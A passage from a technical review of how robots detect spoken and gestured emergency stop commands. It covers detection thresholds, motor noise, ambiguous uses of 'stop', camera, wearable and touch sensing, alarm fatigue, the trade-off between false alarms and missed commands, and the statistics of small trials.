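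A better way to limit false alarms is to adjust the threshold to what the robot is doing. López-Espejo and colleagues describe a voice control system for cars that was more accurate when its threshold varied with the car's speed and direction than when it was fixed. A robot arm could use a low threshold while it moves towards a person and a higher one while it is at rest, when a missed "stop" does less harm.

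The phrase also has to suit the languages spoken in the room. Microsoft advises using a phrase that follows the pronunciation rules of the users' native language, and it lets developers choose which pronunciations to accept. The system raises false alarms if they accept too many and misses commands if they accept too few. Version 0.3.0 of openWakeWord supports only English. A bilingual user may well shout in their first language when frightened, so a home where people speak Spanish and English needs a stop word in each.

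### Motor noise and the robot's own voice

A robot arm's motors tend to be loudest when it moves fast, which is also when a missed command does the most harm. openWakeWord has an optional noise filter, but its makers recommend it for fairly constant noise, so it should help more with a fan than with a motor whose pitch changes as the arm moves. Designers can also mix noise into the training recordings, which López-Espejo and colleagues describe as one of the most popular and effective remedies. For a robot, that noise should include its own motors at different speeds.

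The robot's own speech can drown out the user's voice, and it can trigger a false stop if it contains the stop word. VoiceGuard, for example, asks the user to name the object when a request is unclear, and the user may need to say "stop" during the question. Switching off the microphone while the robot talks would prevent the robot from halting itself, but the detector would miss any command given during that time.

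It is better to subtract the robot's voice from the microphone signal. In adaptive noise cancellation, the software takes a separate recording of the unwanted sound, estimates how it will reach the main microphone, and removes the estimate, adjusting it as conditions change. To remove the robot's voice, the software can use the exact audio it is playing instead of a separate recording. Designers can also keep "stop" out of the robot's vocabulary, so that it says "I'll wait by the door" instead of "I'll stop by the door".

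López-Espejo and colleagues describe a noise cancellation method from Google that learns the background noise just before the keyword, because people are usually silent then. In an emergency, a user may already be shouting "no, no" before the keyword, and the software may treat part of their voice as noise and remove it.

### When "stop" does not mean "stop now"

People also say "stop" to a robot when they do not want it to halt at once. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examines 132 uses of the word from 208 sessions in which people directed a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building by voice. The sessions come from a larger collection that Lukin, Bonial and colleagues describe in *SCOUT*. The operators sat elsewhere, watching a map and asking for photographs. They believed the robot was autonomous, but one experimenter interpreted their orders and another drove it.

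About 71 of the 132 uses came while the robot was carrying out an instruction. Another 47 came while the operator was still giving or clarifying the instruction, and 14 came after the robot had finished, so in nearly half the cases there was no movement to halt. Nobody was in danger in these sessions, and the proportions would probably differ for a robot arm beside a wheelchair. But a keyword spotter would respond to the word in the same way in all of these cases.

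A robot was turning in a circle and taking photographs when the operator noticed a bucket in one of them and said "Stop", followed by "Move toward the red bucket". The operator wanted to end one action and begin another. An emergency detector should halt the robot immediately, without waiting for the next sentence, and the halt should latch, so that the order to move has no effect until the operator resets the robot.

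That would probably happen often enough to be tiresome. The study found no sign of a problem in 59 of the 71 uses during an instruction, and the operator had usually moved on to something else. A robot for everyday use therefore needs a separate pause command that the user can end by voice. Accepting both words, as VoiceGuard does, is not enough, because each needs its own kind of reset.

The operator told the robot to move forward ten feet, then interrupted with "stop" and asked, "do you see any shovels near you?" This "stop" cancelled the plan, so the detector should halt the robot as before, and the controller should also delete the rest of the instruction. Otherwise the robot might drive the remaining distance after the reset. Likewise, an arm that halts on the way to someone's mouth should not continue there after a reset. The detector cannot distinguish the shovel case from the bucket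 case when it registers the word, so the controller should delete the old plan in both.

In the command "Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall", "stop" sets a condition for later. If the robot is already moving, the detector should still halt it, though the speaker did not ask for that, because the detector would have to wait for the next words to discover the condition, and a person in danger may also keep talking after "stop", as in "stop, my hand". If the robot is at rest, a latched halt would prevent it from starting. The detector could instead cancel the instruction without latching and have the robot ask the user to rephrase it, for example as "go as far as the wall".

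*Making Sense of Stop* recommends that robots ignore "stop" when it only indicates where a movement should end, or when it comes just as the robot finishes. This is sensible for the robot's route-planning software, but an emergency detector should not follow the recommendation, because it would have to interpret the sentence before acting.

Another operator in the study halted the robot by saying "okay stop". This word order is harmless on the arm that "OKAY" releases, because "stop" comes last. But a user who said "stop, okay?" would halt the arm and then immediately release it.

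## How a system detects a stop gesture

A gesture detector works much like a keyword spotter, computing a score and comparing it with a detection threshold. But people move their hands more often than they speak, so the detector has to distinguish a deliberate stop gesture from ordinary reaching, scratching and pointing.

### From camera image to halt

Most gesture detectors use a camera. Abdullah and Bilal (2026), in *Gesture-Based Control for Human-Centric Manufacturing in Industry 5.0*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describe a laboratory system in which a worker directs a transport robot and a conveyor belt with arm poses. To stop either machine, the worker puts both hands to their ears. The system handles the pose in five steps:

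1. It finds the person. Two fixed cameras, about 90 degrees apart, watch a defined working area.
2. It locates points on the body. Software estimates the positions of 17 points, such as the nose, ears, elbows and hands, 20 times a second.
3. It classifies the pose with simple rules. For the stop pose, each wrist must be within 3 centimetres of the ear on the same side.
4. It requires the pose to persist, for one second if the command is "stop" and three seconds if it is anything else.
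5. It acts. The program sends the stop to the robot by a more direct route than ordinary commands take, and deletes any missions still waiting.

Other systems analyse only the hand and learn the signs from examples instead of following written rules. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction*, locate 21 points on a diver's hand and compare them with 700 stored examples of each gesture. Hubert, Odic and colleagues (2025), in *MuViH*, instead use one neural network to find the hand and another to classify the cropped picture. Both methods take less than 40 milliseconds per image, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels less than 1 centimetre in that time. Most of the delay in a gesture stop comes from the fourth step.

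The Chalmers system recognised the gesture in all 50 trials, with no false triggers. But the trials used deliberate poses in a known spot, so they give little evidence of how often ordinary work would stop the robot by mistake. The 3-centimetre rule could also cause misses outside the laboratory, for example if ear defenders keep the wrists away from the ears. Abdullah and Bilal do not present the stop as a certified safety function.

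One optional setting makes the robot ignore gestures from anyone who is not facing it. The program counts a person as facing the robot if their nose is closer to it than either ear. This filter is sensible for a command like "fetch the next load", but in the thesis's outline of the program it also applies to the stop. A worker looking at an injured colleague instead of the robot could therefore hold the correct pose without stopping the robot. A stop command should be exempt from such checks.

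### Hidden hands and unfamiliar people

A camera misses a gesture if something blocks its view. Hubert and colleagues placed six cameras around a table where a robot arm finishes metal parts, and filmed 20 people making ten gestures while the arm sometimes hid their hands. The system identified 72.8% of the gestures from single images, and 86.8% when it averaged the scores from the two or three cameras covering each spot.

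Suppose one camera, with a poor view, scores a sign as 0.4 for "stop" and 0.5 for "cancel", and another scores it as 0.8 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the system correctly chooses "stop". Averaging can fail when two cameras with a bad view outweigh one with a good view. An emergency detector could instead halt the robot whenever any camera gives "stop" a high score, but this would cause more false alarms.

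The accuracy figure for a single gesture can be misleading. Hubert and colleagues report 98.8% for "stop", but that includes about 74,000 images of other gestures, nearly all of which the classifier correctly labelled as not "stop". Of the 4,625 images that did show the stop sign, it recognised 4,079, or 88%. It misclassified most of the rest as "cancel", in which the hands line up in a similar way. A person had already marked the hands in these images, so the full system, which must find the hands itself, would probably miss more stop signs.

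Detectors also do worse with people unlike those in their training images. Only one of the 20 participants had dark skin. The researchers trained the system on other people, then tested it on this person and three others. It identified 13% of this person's gestures, compared with 82% for the other three. A factory that installed this detector could have a stop command that works for most of its staff but rarely for some.

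Besides skin colour, whether a person appeared in the training images can affect detection. In *FR-GESTURE*, Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues (2026) trained four image classifiers to recognise signs for directing rescue robots. They measured performance with the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false detections. The best classifier scored 96.4% when the test images showed people it had trained on, and 87.7% on a person it had never seen. The other three fell to between 40% and 66% on the unseen person. All seven people in the images wore casual clothes, so the scores might drop further for a firefighter in gloves and a helmet.

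*A review on deep learning for vision-based hand detection, hand segmentation* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2026) found that research on hand recognition for robots has neglected scenes with several people, long distances and multi-camera setups, and lacks consistent tests of speed. These gaps matter for a stop gesture because the person signalling may be across the room with a co-worker in between.

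### Sensors on the body and in the robot

A wearable sensor can detect a gesture without a view of the person. In *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control*, Gregory, Reardon and colleagues (2019) gave six people a glove that tracks finger and hand movements, and had them direct a wheeled robot through places such as an underground station. The glove worked even when a wall separated the person from the robot. But it depended on a radio link, and its measurements drifted until it needed recalibrating. It also needed calibrating for each user, because some people make a fist with the thumb on top and others with the thumb at the side.

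Radar can detect gestures without light or a worn device. In *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees* (2025), a person draws an "S" in the air to stop a robot arm. This gesture is a poor choice for an emergency because drawing a letter takes longer than raising a hand and is harder to do in a panic. In another of the paper's tests, the same "S" makes the arm put an object down.

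The paper's speed control is a better model for safety. Each gesture sets the arm moving, and the arm slows to a standstill unless another gesture follows. If the radar stops detecting the hand, the arm stops.

A person can also signal by touching the robot. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, used the sensors already in a robot arm's joints to distinguish a tap, a push and a grab. With the arm in a position not used in training, one of their two best models missed 2% of contacts and detected the rest in 48 milliseconds on average. This method suits someone the arm is pressing against, who may be unable to reach a button or get a hand in front of a camera. It does not suit people who cannot lift their arms or who see the danger from across the room.

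The arm would not need to distinguish a tap from a push to obey a stop command, because it could halt on any unexpected contact. False alarms would still be a problem, since the same model wrongly reported contact in 4.6% of cases where there was none. The recordings contain a new stretch of data every 0.07 seconds, so if these errors were spread evenly, there would be a false contact every second or two. The true rate is probably lower, because the count includes moments just after a real touch ended. Song and colleagues tested only one type of robot, with touches near the end of the arm.

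| | Camera | Worn sensor | Touching the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Light | Usually needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Device on the person | None | A ring, glove or armband, charged and connected | None |
| Reach | Several metres | As far as the radio link | Arm's length |
| Typical miss | Something hides the hand | The device drifts, loses its link or is in a drawer | The person cannot reach the robot |
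| Typical false alarm | A similar pose during work | A similar movement during work | A bump, or a change in load |

A camera is the best choice where visitors come and go, because they need no equipment. A worn sensor suits a regular user who moves between rooms. On a robot arm that works close to people, touch sensing is worth adding to either one.

### Telling a command from ordinary movement

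*A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts* (2015) shows how often a detector can mistake everyday movement for a command. The researchers ran a gesture detector on recordings of people who were not trying to signal, and it reported a false gesture every 5.1 seconds per person. Poor body tracking caused many of the errors. Where tracking was good, the errors usually came from people handling objects, gesturing while talking, touching their own bodies, shifting position or stretching. Detectors have improved since then, but people still make these movements.

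One remedy is to reject uncertain inputs. A classifier that must choose between seven gestures will assign one of them to any hand in view, even a hand that is making none of them. Liu and colleagues' system therefore discards any hand shape that is too different from all its stored examples. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a robot whose classifier puts every hand shape that is not a command into a separate category, which the robot ignores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware hand gesture recognition for safety-critical and emergency human‐robot interaction*, designed a recogniser for emergencies that accounts for its own uncertainty.

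A detector that rejects gestures too different from its examples can miss a real stop command, because a frightened person may raise a hand only halfway or with bent fingers. The detector should therefore accept a sloppy "stop" more readily than a sloppy "go".

Another remedy is to have the system ignore all gestures until the person makes an activation pose, the equivalent of a wake word. *Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition on Existing Devices* (2014) describes a detector that senses hand movements through their effect on radio signals. In a busy office, requiring a starting gesture cut its false detections from about 2.3 a minute to about one an hour.

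*On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes an armband that reads muscle signals and is activated by a finger snap. While 20 people walked, typed and drove, the system ignored over 99.9% of unrelated muscle activity. The researchers chose to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false activations, because a user can repeat a missed command. That trade-off is reasonable for dismissing an alarm clock, but a person about to be hit by a robot arm may not have time to snap again.

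Liu and colleagues tested how requiring an activation pose before a command affected false and missed commands in a laboratory tank and a swimming pool. Their activation pose, "Hold", also tells the underwater robot to keep its position. The requirement reduced the share of intervals between trials with false commands from 35% to 8%, but raised the share of real commands missed from 13% to 30%. Most of the extra misses happened because the system briefly mistook the diver's hand for a different command just after activation, which used up the activation.

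A stop command should therefore never need an activation pose. The divers' "Hold" doesn't need one, and it takes effect at once and overrides everything else. But "Hold" also unlocks the robot's other commands, so a false "Hold" keeps the robot in place but opens a five-second window in which the next gesture can move it. Most of the remaining false commands arose this way. It would be safer to use separate signs for stopping the robot and for unlocking its other commands.

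### Why hold time costs delay

Hold time is how long a pose must persist before the system acts. It helps filter out accidental poses, which are usually brief. A hand reaching for a shelf may look like a stop gesture for a tenth of a second, while a person who means "stop" will probably keep the hand up for longer. The hold time also delays the system's response to every real command.

Liu and colleagues replayed their recordings with different hold times for "Surfacing", the thumbs-up that sends the robot upwards. With no hold time, the robot would have surfaced by mistake in 11 of 63 trials of other commands. A hold time of 0.3 seconds reduced this to 2, but genuine "Surfacing" commands took about 0.39 seconds longer on average. The number that succeeded also fell from 24 of 30 to 22, because the system recognised two of the gestures too briefly for them to count. A hold time of 0.4 seconds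 prevented no more mistakes, and only 19 genuine commands succeeded.

The best hold time depends on the sensor and the people using it. *SonarWatch* (2024) describes a smartwatch that senses gestures with ultrasound and counts a gesture only if three successive readings agree. This rule removed 42 of 103 false detections, a much smaller share than in the pool.

The delay is more serious for a stop than for most commands. The transport robot in the Chalmers laboratory can move at up to 1.2 metres a second, so it could travel 1.2 metres during the one-second hold before it began to brake. Abdullah and Bilal were right to make this hold shorter than the three seconds for other commands, but one second is still long for someone in the robot's path.

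A strict hold time can also cause the system to miss a gesture that the person makes correctly. Suppose a camera checks the pose 20 times a second, and each check has a 2% chance of failing because of a blurred image or a misplaced point. If a single failure restarts the clock and failures are independent, a one-second hold will succeed at the first attempt only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A majority vote tolerates occasional failures. Song and colleagues use the majority of three successive readings, and Eddy and colleagues use the majority of five, which takes a quarter of a second.

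A robot can reduce both delay and unnecessary full stops by responding in stages, as with an early and a late score for speech. It could begin to brake as soon as it detects a possible stop gesture, latch the halt if the gesture persists for 0.3 seconds, and otherwise speed up again. A person reaching for a shelf would then cause a brief slowdown instead of a full stop. Commands that start a movement can have a longer hold time because a delay in starting is seldom dangerous.

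### Speech and gesture on the same robot

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared spoken and gestured stops in *OpenZilo*. Ten members of their laboratory wore a smart ring containing microphones and a motion sensor to control a wheeled, four-legged robot. They stopped the robot by speaking in Mandarin or by briefly moving the ring upwards. A stop counted as successful only if the command brought the robot to a verified standstill.

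The researchers tested the stop command in two ways. In the isolated trials, the participant gave a single stop command while the robot was moving. In the longer task, the participant started the robot by voice and then, on cue, turned it four times and stopped it.

| | Speech | Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Successful stops, isolated trials | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Median time from end of command to standstill | 1.32 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
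| Successful stops, longer task | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Median time from cue to standstill | 2.18 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Middle half of times from cue | 1.85 to 2.61 seconds | 1.01 to 1.52 seconds |

The success rates do not show that either method is more reliable. Speech did better in the isolated trials and gesture did better in the task, but only by one or two stops out of 50. Even if the trials were independent, 46 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 98%. They were not independent, because the same ten people did all of them. Some of the stops also counted towards both sets of results, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

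The difference in time is much larger, with the median gestured stop coming 0.94 seconds sooner after the cue. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 23 centimetres in that time. These medians include only successful stops, and the participants knew a cue was coming. Both times would probably be longer in a real emergency.

Most of the gap seems to come from the software. Subtracting the time after the command from the time after the cue leaves roughly 0.86 seconds for noticing the cue and speaking, and 0.75 seconds for noticing it and moving the ring. This estimate is rough because the medians come from partly different trials, but it suggests that people can say "stop" almost as quickly as they can gesture it.

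The speech took longer to process because the system transcribed it with Whisper, a general speech recognition model, before searching for a command. Xiao and Cossovich's keyword spotter halted their robot arm 0.21 seconds after the end of the word. With a detector that fast, speech might stop this robot about as quickly as a gesture. The study is good evidence that a gesture can be faster than transcribed speech, but not that gestures are faster in general.

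In the isolated trials, the system recognised one spoken stop and one gestured stop that did not halt the robot. A report of recognition accuracy alone would have left out both failures.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Ding and colleagues did not measure how often the ring would stop the robot by mistake during ordinary activity. People also make a brief upward hand movement when they push up their glasses or answer the phone. The ring might therefore need a longer or more unusual gesture for everyday use, which would reduce its advantage over speech.

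### A fist or an open palm

Even a perfectly recognised sign is dangerous if the robot assigns it a different meaning from the one the person intended. Foteinos and colleagues based their 12 rescue signs on signals that firefighters and tactical teams already use, and refined them with experienced first responders. In their set, a fist at head height means "freeze". Other robots stop for an open palm and treat a fist as a different command.

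| Sign | Stops the robot or keeps it in place | Means something else |
|---|---|---|
| Fist | Foteinos and colleagues: "freeze" | Gregory and colleagues: a command is coming. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*: "follow". Hubert and colleagues: choose a tool or setting |
| Open palm or hand | Gregory and colleagues: "stop". *Robotic Contextual Awareness*: "wait" | |
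| Both hands at the ears | Abdullah and Bilal: "stop" | Foteinos and colleagues: "I lost connection" |

A firefighter who signals "freeze" with a fist to the robot in *Robotic Contextual Awareness* could therefore make it follow them. With the army glove, the same fist would produce a short vibration, and the robot would carry on while waiting for the rest of the command. Both robots would have recognized the fist correctly, so better recognition would not prevent these errors and might make them more consistent.

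The safest solution is to accept both signs as stop commands and never use either to start a movement. A person used to either convention can then halt the robot, and the worst result of a mix-up is an unnecessary stop. However, this causes more false alarms, because people open and close their hands all day. Requiring the hand to be at head height, as in the rescue signs, would filter out much of this ordinary movement, but it would also prevent anyone who cannot raise an arm from using the signs.

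Hubert and colleagues chose a two-handed stop sign because a passer-by is unlikely to make one by accident. But someone who is holding a tool or has one hand trapped cannot make it. A person may also get one hand into position before the other. The divers' robot had a two-handed command, "Surfacing Top", that began with the same thumbs-up as "Surfacing", and in seven of nine attempts the system reported "Surfacing" first. If half of a two-handed stop sign resembled a command to move, the robot could start moving when someone was trying to stop it.

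A small set of signs is easier for a system to recognise. In a separate test with recorded ring movements, the more accurate of two recognisers identified 95.0% of gestures from a set of four and 88.2% from a set of twelve. A small set also leaves people less to remember, though some signs are easier to remember than others. Liu and colleagues showed 30 people with no diving experience one of three sets of six signs, using a five-second video for each sign. Shortly afterwards, participants correctly reproduced 93% of the signs from the researchers' own set, but only 65% from the least memorable set. The participants were not in danger during the test, and people need to remember a stop sign for much longer than a few minutes.

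## False alarms, missed commands and delay

Choosing a detection threshold means trading false alarms against misses. Designers can compare thresholds by estimating what each kind of error costs.

### The cost of a threshold

Suppose that a detector gives f false alarms per hour, and that each one costs F. Emergencies happen r times per hour, the detector misses a command with probability m, and each miss costs M. The expected cost per hour is:

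fF + rmM

The first term is the loss from false alarms and the second is the loss from misses. F and M can be in minutes, money or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistive arm has one emergency per 1,000 hours of use, so r is 0.001. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm, perhaps a minute spent resetting the arm, and a missed command does 10,000 units.

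| Threshold | False alarms per hour (f) | Miss probability (m) | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total cost per hour | Genuine share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.8% |
| High | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 2.005 | 14% |

The medium threshold gives the lowest loss, but only by a small margin. The low threshold would give a lower loss if a miss counted as more than 11,250 units, and the high threshold would do so only if a miss counted as less than about 320. A designer can therefore reject the high threshold without knowing exactly how bad an injury would be, but choosing between the low and medium thresholds takes a more precise estimate than anyone is likely to have.

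The last column compares the false and genuine halts a user experiences. At the medium threshold, the arm halts by mistake 0.05 times per hour and for a real emergency 0.00094 times per hour (0.001 × 0.94), or about 53 false halts for every genuine one. At the low threshold, the ratio is about 510 to one. Genuine halts are a small share of the total even with a good detector, because emergencies are rare.

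The formula assumes that false alarms do not change how people behave. If they led the user of the low-threshold arm to switch off its detector 14% of the time, and emergencies were just as likely while it was off, the total cost would rise from 0.70 to about 2.0, as high as with the high threshold.

### Why people switch alarms off

The best evidence on how people respond to too many alarms comes from hospitals. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications on the problem in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. Staff who hear too many alarms that need no action become less sensitive to alarms and respond late or not at all. They may also stop trusting the system and ignore a real alarm, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect.

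Some staff go further and silence the alarms. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also describes a patient who died of unnoticed breathing trouble because staff had turned the alarms off after an operation and not turned them back on. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) recalled a patient whose blood pressure dropped suddenly while its alarm was silenced. Staff noticed late but resuscitated the patient.

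Hospital alarms happen much more often than the false stops in the example above. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% need no action. In the example, 98% of the halts at the medium threshold are false, but they come only once every 20 hours of use. A user would probably tolerate that much better than a nurse tolerates hundreds of alarms a day.

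The other difference makes false stops worse, because the user cannot ignore them. A nurse can carry on working through an alarm, but a person whose robotic arm has halted halfway to their mouth cannot carry on eating. They can avoid the interruption only by disabling the detector.

Some factory workers disable safety equipment that gets in their way. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, cites a 2006 study that found people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports a later survey in which 840 workplace safety specialists estimated that more than a quarter of machines had manipulated safeguards. KAN (2012), a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, found that many such machines offered no safe way to set them up or clear a fault, and that others offered one that was awkward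 to use.

DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that supervisors tolerated bypassing more often than expected, and that bypassing and accidents were more common where they did. None of this research is about spoken stops, and few of the bypassed safeguards would have been giving false alarms. But it suggests that telling users to leave the detector on will not be enough. A maker should record how often users switch the detector off, count the hours it is off as misses, and prevent the arm from approaching anyone's face during that time.

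### Measured false activations

Nobody seems to have published a long-term false alarm rate for a spoken emergency stop. The closest evidence comes from wake words, which a device also has to pick out from hours of unrelated sound.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played 13 days of television, news and recorded speech to 11 smart speakers, twice over. They counted 198 false triggers for Microsoft's Cortana, 100 for "Alexa" and 9 for "Hey Siri", or roughly one for every 1.6 hours of audio for Cortana and one for every 35 hours for Siri. Many of the triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

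These counts include triggers that the manufacturer's servers later rejected. Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8 of Cortana's, so its users would have noticed few of them. An emergency stop should not wait for a server, so the relevant count is the one that includes rejected triggers. Schönherr and colleagues also found that an Amazon Echo lowers its wake-word detection threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 while it plays music or handles a call. Amazon apparently accepts more false alarms when the device's own sound makes the wake word harder to detect. A noisy robot arm could likewise lower its threshold for detecting a stop command while it is making noise.

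In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers and measured up to 0.95 false activations per hour. Most of these activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays. So if an engineer replays the sound that caused a false halt and the robot arm keeps moving, the engineer can't conclude that the fault is gone.

Three papers from 2026 give hourly rates for newer detectors. Kim and colleagues tested a full-size and a reduced version of their detector for "Hey Snips". In *Normalise or condition?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues built a detector that runs on a drone and recognises ten spoken commands, including "stop". *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* describes a phone program that listens for signs of distress and alerts the owner's friends.

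| Detector | Sound it processed | False alarms per hour | Commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, full size | Speech without the phrase | 0.47 | 4.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, reduced | Speech without the phrase | 0.26 | 6.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Rotor noise | About 1 | 14.5%, with voice and rotors equally loud |
| Lin and colleagues | Rotors plus sounds such as knocks and traffic | 25 to 50 | Not reported |
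| Lin and colleagues | Rotors plus nearby speech | Over 100 | Not reported |
| *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* | Volunteers' daily lives | About 0.3 | Not reported for this test |

Comparing error rates may do little to help choose between Kim and colleagues' two versions. Using the costs from the invented example, the full-size detector's total is 0.92 units per hour and the reduced one's is 0.93.

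In the drone results, the false alarm rate depended heavily on the background sound. A maker who tested only with rotor noise would report about one false alarm per hour, while a drone near a road or a conversation would have dozens. The comparison somewhat overstates the detector's weakness, because false alarms for all ten commands are counted and the nearby speech contained some of the command words. Training the detector to reject other sounds and words roughly halved the false alarms. Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word, which is sensible for "left" and "up" but would delay "stop".

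They also found that tests on short clips can be misleading. Two ways of subtracting the rotor noise made the detector slightly more accurate on one-second clips, but raised false alarms on continuous rotor noise from about one per hour to about eight. Anyone buying a stop detector should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per hour of continuous sound.

The share of commands missed on the drone depended heavily on how loud the voice was relative to the rotors. When the rotor noise had ten times the power of the voice, the best detector missed about 40% of commands at a rate of one false alarm per hour. Some detectors also tracked the rotor noise over the previous two seconds, and these became 9 to 16 percentage points less accurate when the rotors had just changed speed. This matters because a drone changes rotor speed when it manoeuvres, which is when somebody may need to stop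 it.

An average rate can hide large differences between people. In the distress test, one volunteer's phone produced a large share of the false alarms. They came in bursts, so the program could merge many of them into one message. A latched stop also merges a burst, but once the user resets the arm, the same noise can halt it again.

Some studies report false alarms as a percentage, which is hard to interpret. The eye-controlled glasses in *VergeIO* (2025) wrongly accepted as commands 2.43% of the short stretches of data recorded while people ate. If the glasses checked one stretch per second, that would mean 87 false alarms per hour. Requiring a raised eyebrow before each command cut the rate to 0.005%, or about one false alarm every five or six hours on the same assumption.

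Speech not meant for the device is a particular problem for the people most likely to own an assistive arm. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant whose users were mostly aged 60 to 90. Of 3,030 different inputs that the assistant failed to understand, 71% were unintended, such as speech from a television or a remark to someone else. The watch listened only after a touch or after it had spoken, so a stop detector, which listens all the time, would pick up far more of this speech.

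A maker might try to filter out false alarms with a second check. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, tested a language model that judges whether the user meant to activate a voice assistant. When set to reject activations it judged unintended with at least 85% confidence, it caught 55% of the unintended ones but also rejected 21% of the genuine requests recorded in difficult conditions, such as background noise. Raising the required confidence to 90% reduced these figures to 25% and 11%. A version that learned from users' reactions did better, catching 41% of the unintended activations and rejecting 6.5% of the genuine requests. At that rate, the check would still block about one in fifteen stop commands, in addition to those the detector missed.

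### What small tests prove

Most stop commands in the research literature were tested a few dozen times at most. Xiao and Cossovich's arm, for example, halted in 20 out of 20 trials. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 13.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above 13.9% at 95% confidence.

| Trials, all successful | Highest miss rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
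|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the arm that "OKAY" releases, if each of its three participants said "stop" only once. The third row applies to the hands-to-ears pose at Chalmers. With more than about 20 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Showing a miss rate under 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 in total to support the same claim. A maker who changes the detector after a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different detector.

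The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose four people each say "stop" five times, and the detector either always or never recognises a given person. The 20 trials contain only as much information as four, so the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. Real detectors are less extreme, but Hubert and colleagues' system did far worse with one person than with others. Testing 299 people once each is better than testing one person 299 times. Even then, the result is an average and may hide a small group for whom the command rarely works.

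A similar calculation works for false alarms, with hours in place of trials. If a detector gives no false alarms in T hours, its true rate could be as high as 3/T per hour. Earshot's test ran for 1.8 hours without a false alarm, so the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per hour. One of Lin and colleagues' detectors gave none in 4.4 hours of rotor noise, so its rate could be as high as 0.7 per hour. To show that a detector meets the medium threshold's rate of 0.05 per hour, a maker would need to run it for 60 hours without a false alarm in the kind of home or factory where people will use it.

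Hours of testing for false alarms are easy to collect because a detector can run in the background without controlling anything. Misses are harder to measure. At one emergency per 1,000 hours, observing 299 real emergencies would take 299,000 hours of use, so makers have to stage emergencies instead.

### Combining voice and gesture

A robot can halt if it detects either a spoken stop or a gestured one. In Ding and colleagues' smart-ring task, 6% of spoken stops and 4% of gestured stops failed. At these rates, if a person in danger gives both signals and the failures are independent, both would fail in 0.06 × 0.04, or 0.24%, of emergencies.

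The two channels are unlikely to fail independently. A robot arm that swings between a person and the sensors can muffle the voice and hide the hand. On the smart ring, a flat battery disables both channels, and Ding and colleagues estimate that the battery lasts only about four hours with both running. If a shared cause like these disables both channels in 2% of emergencies, and they fail independently at the usual rates in the other 98%, the combined miss rate is 2% + 0.98 × 0.24%, or about 2.2%. That is about nine times the 0.24% estimate for independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Putting the microphone and the camera on separate computers and power supplies would probably help more than improving either detector.

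The robot could instead halt only when it detects both signals. It would then miss a command if it failed to detect either signal, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or 9.8%, if the failures are independent. Requiring both therefore misses more commands than using either channel alone. It also takes two actions, where an emergency stop should need only one.

Requiring both voice and gesture almost eliminates false alarms. If each channel gives 0.5 false alarms per hour at random times, halting on either gives one per hour. Halting only when both trigger within two seconds of each other would give about one in 3,600 hours. With the costs from the invented example, requiring both costs less once each channel gives more than about 0.47 false alarms per hour. At that rate, a designer should improve the detectors before accepting a system that misses one emergency in ten.

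The low miss rate for halting on either signal also depends on the person giving both. If someone only shouts, the system still misses 6% of voice commands. Gesture detection helps that person only if they switch to a gesture after the shout fails, and by then the robot has moved further.

### Delay as distance

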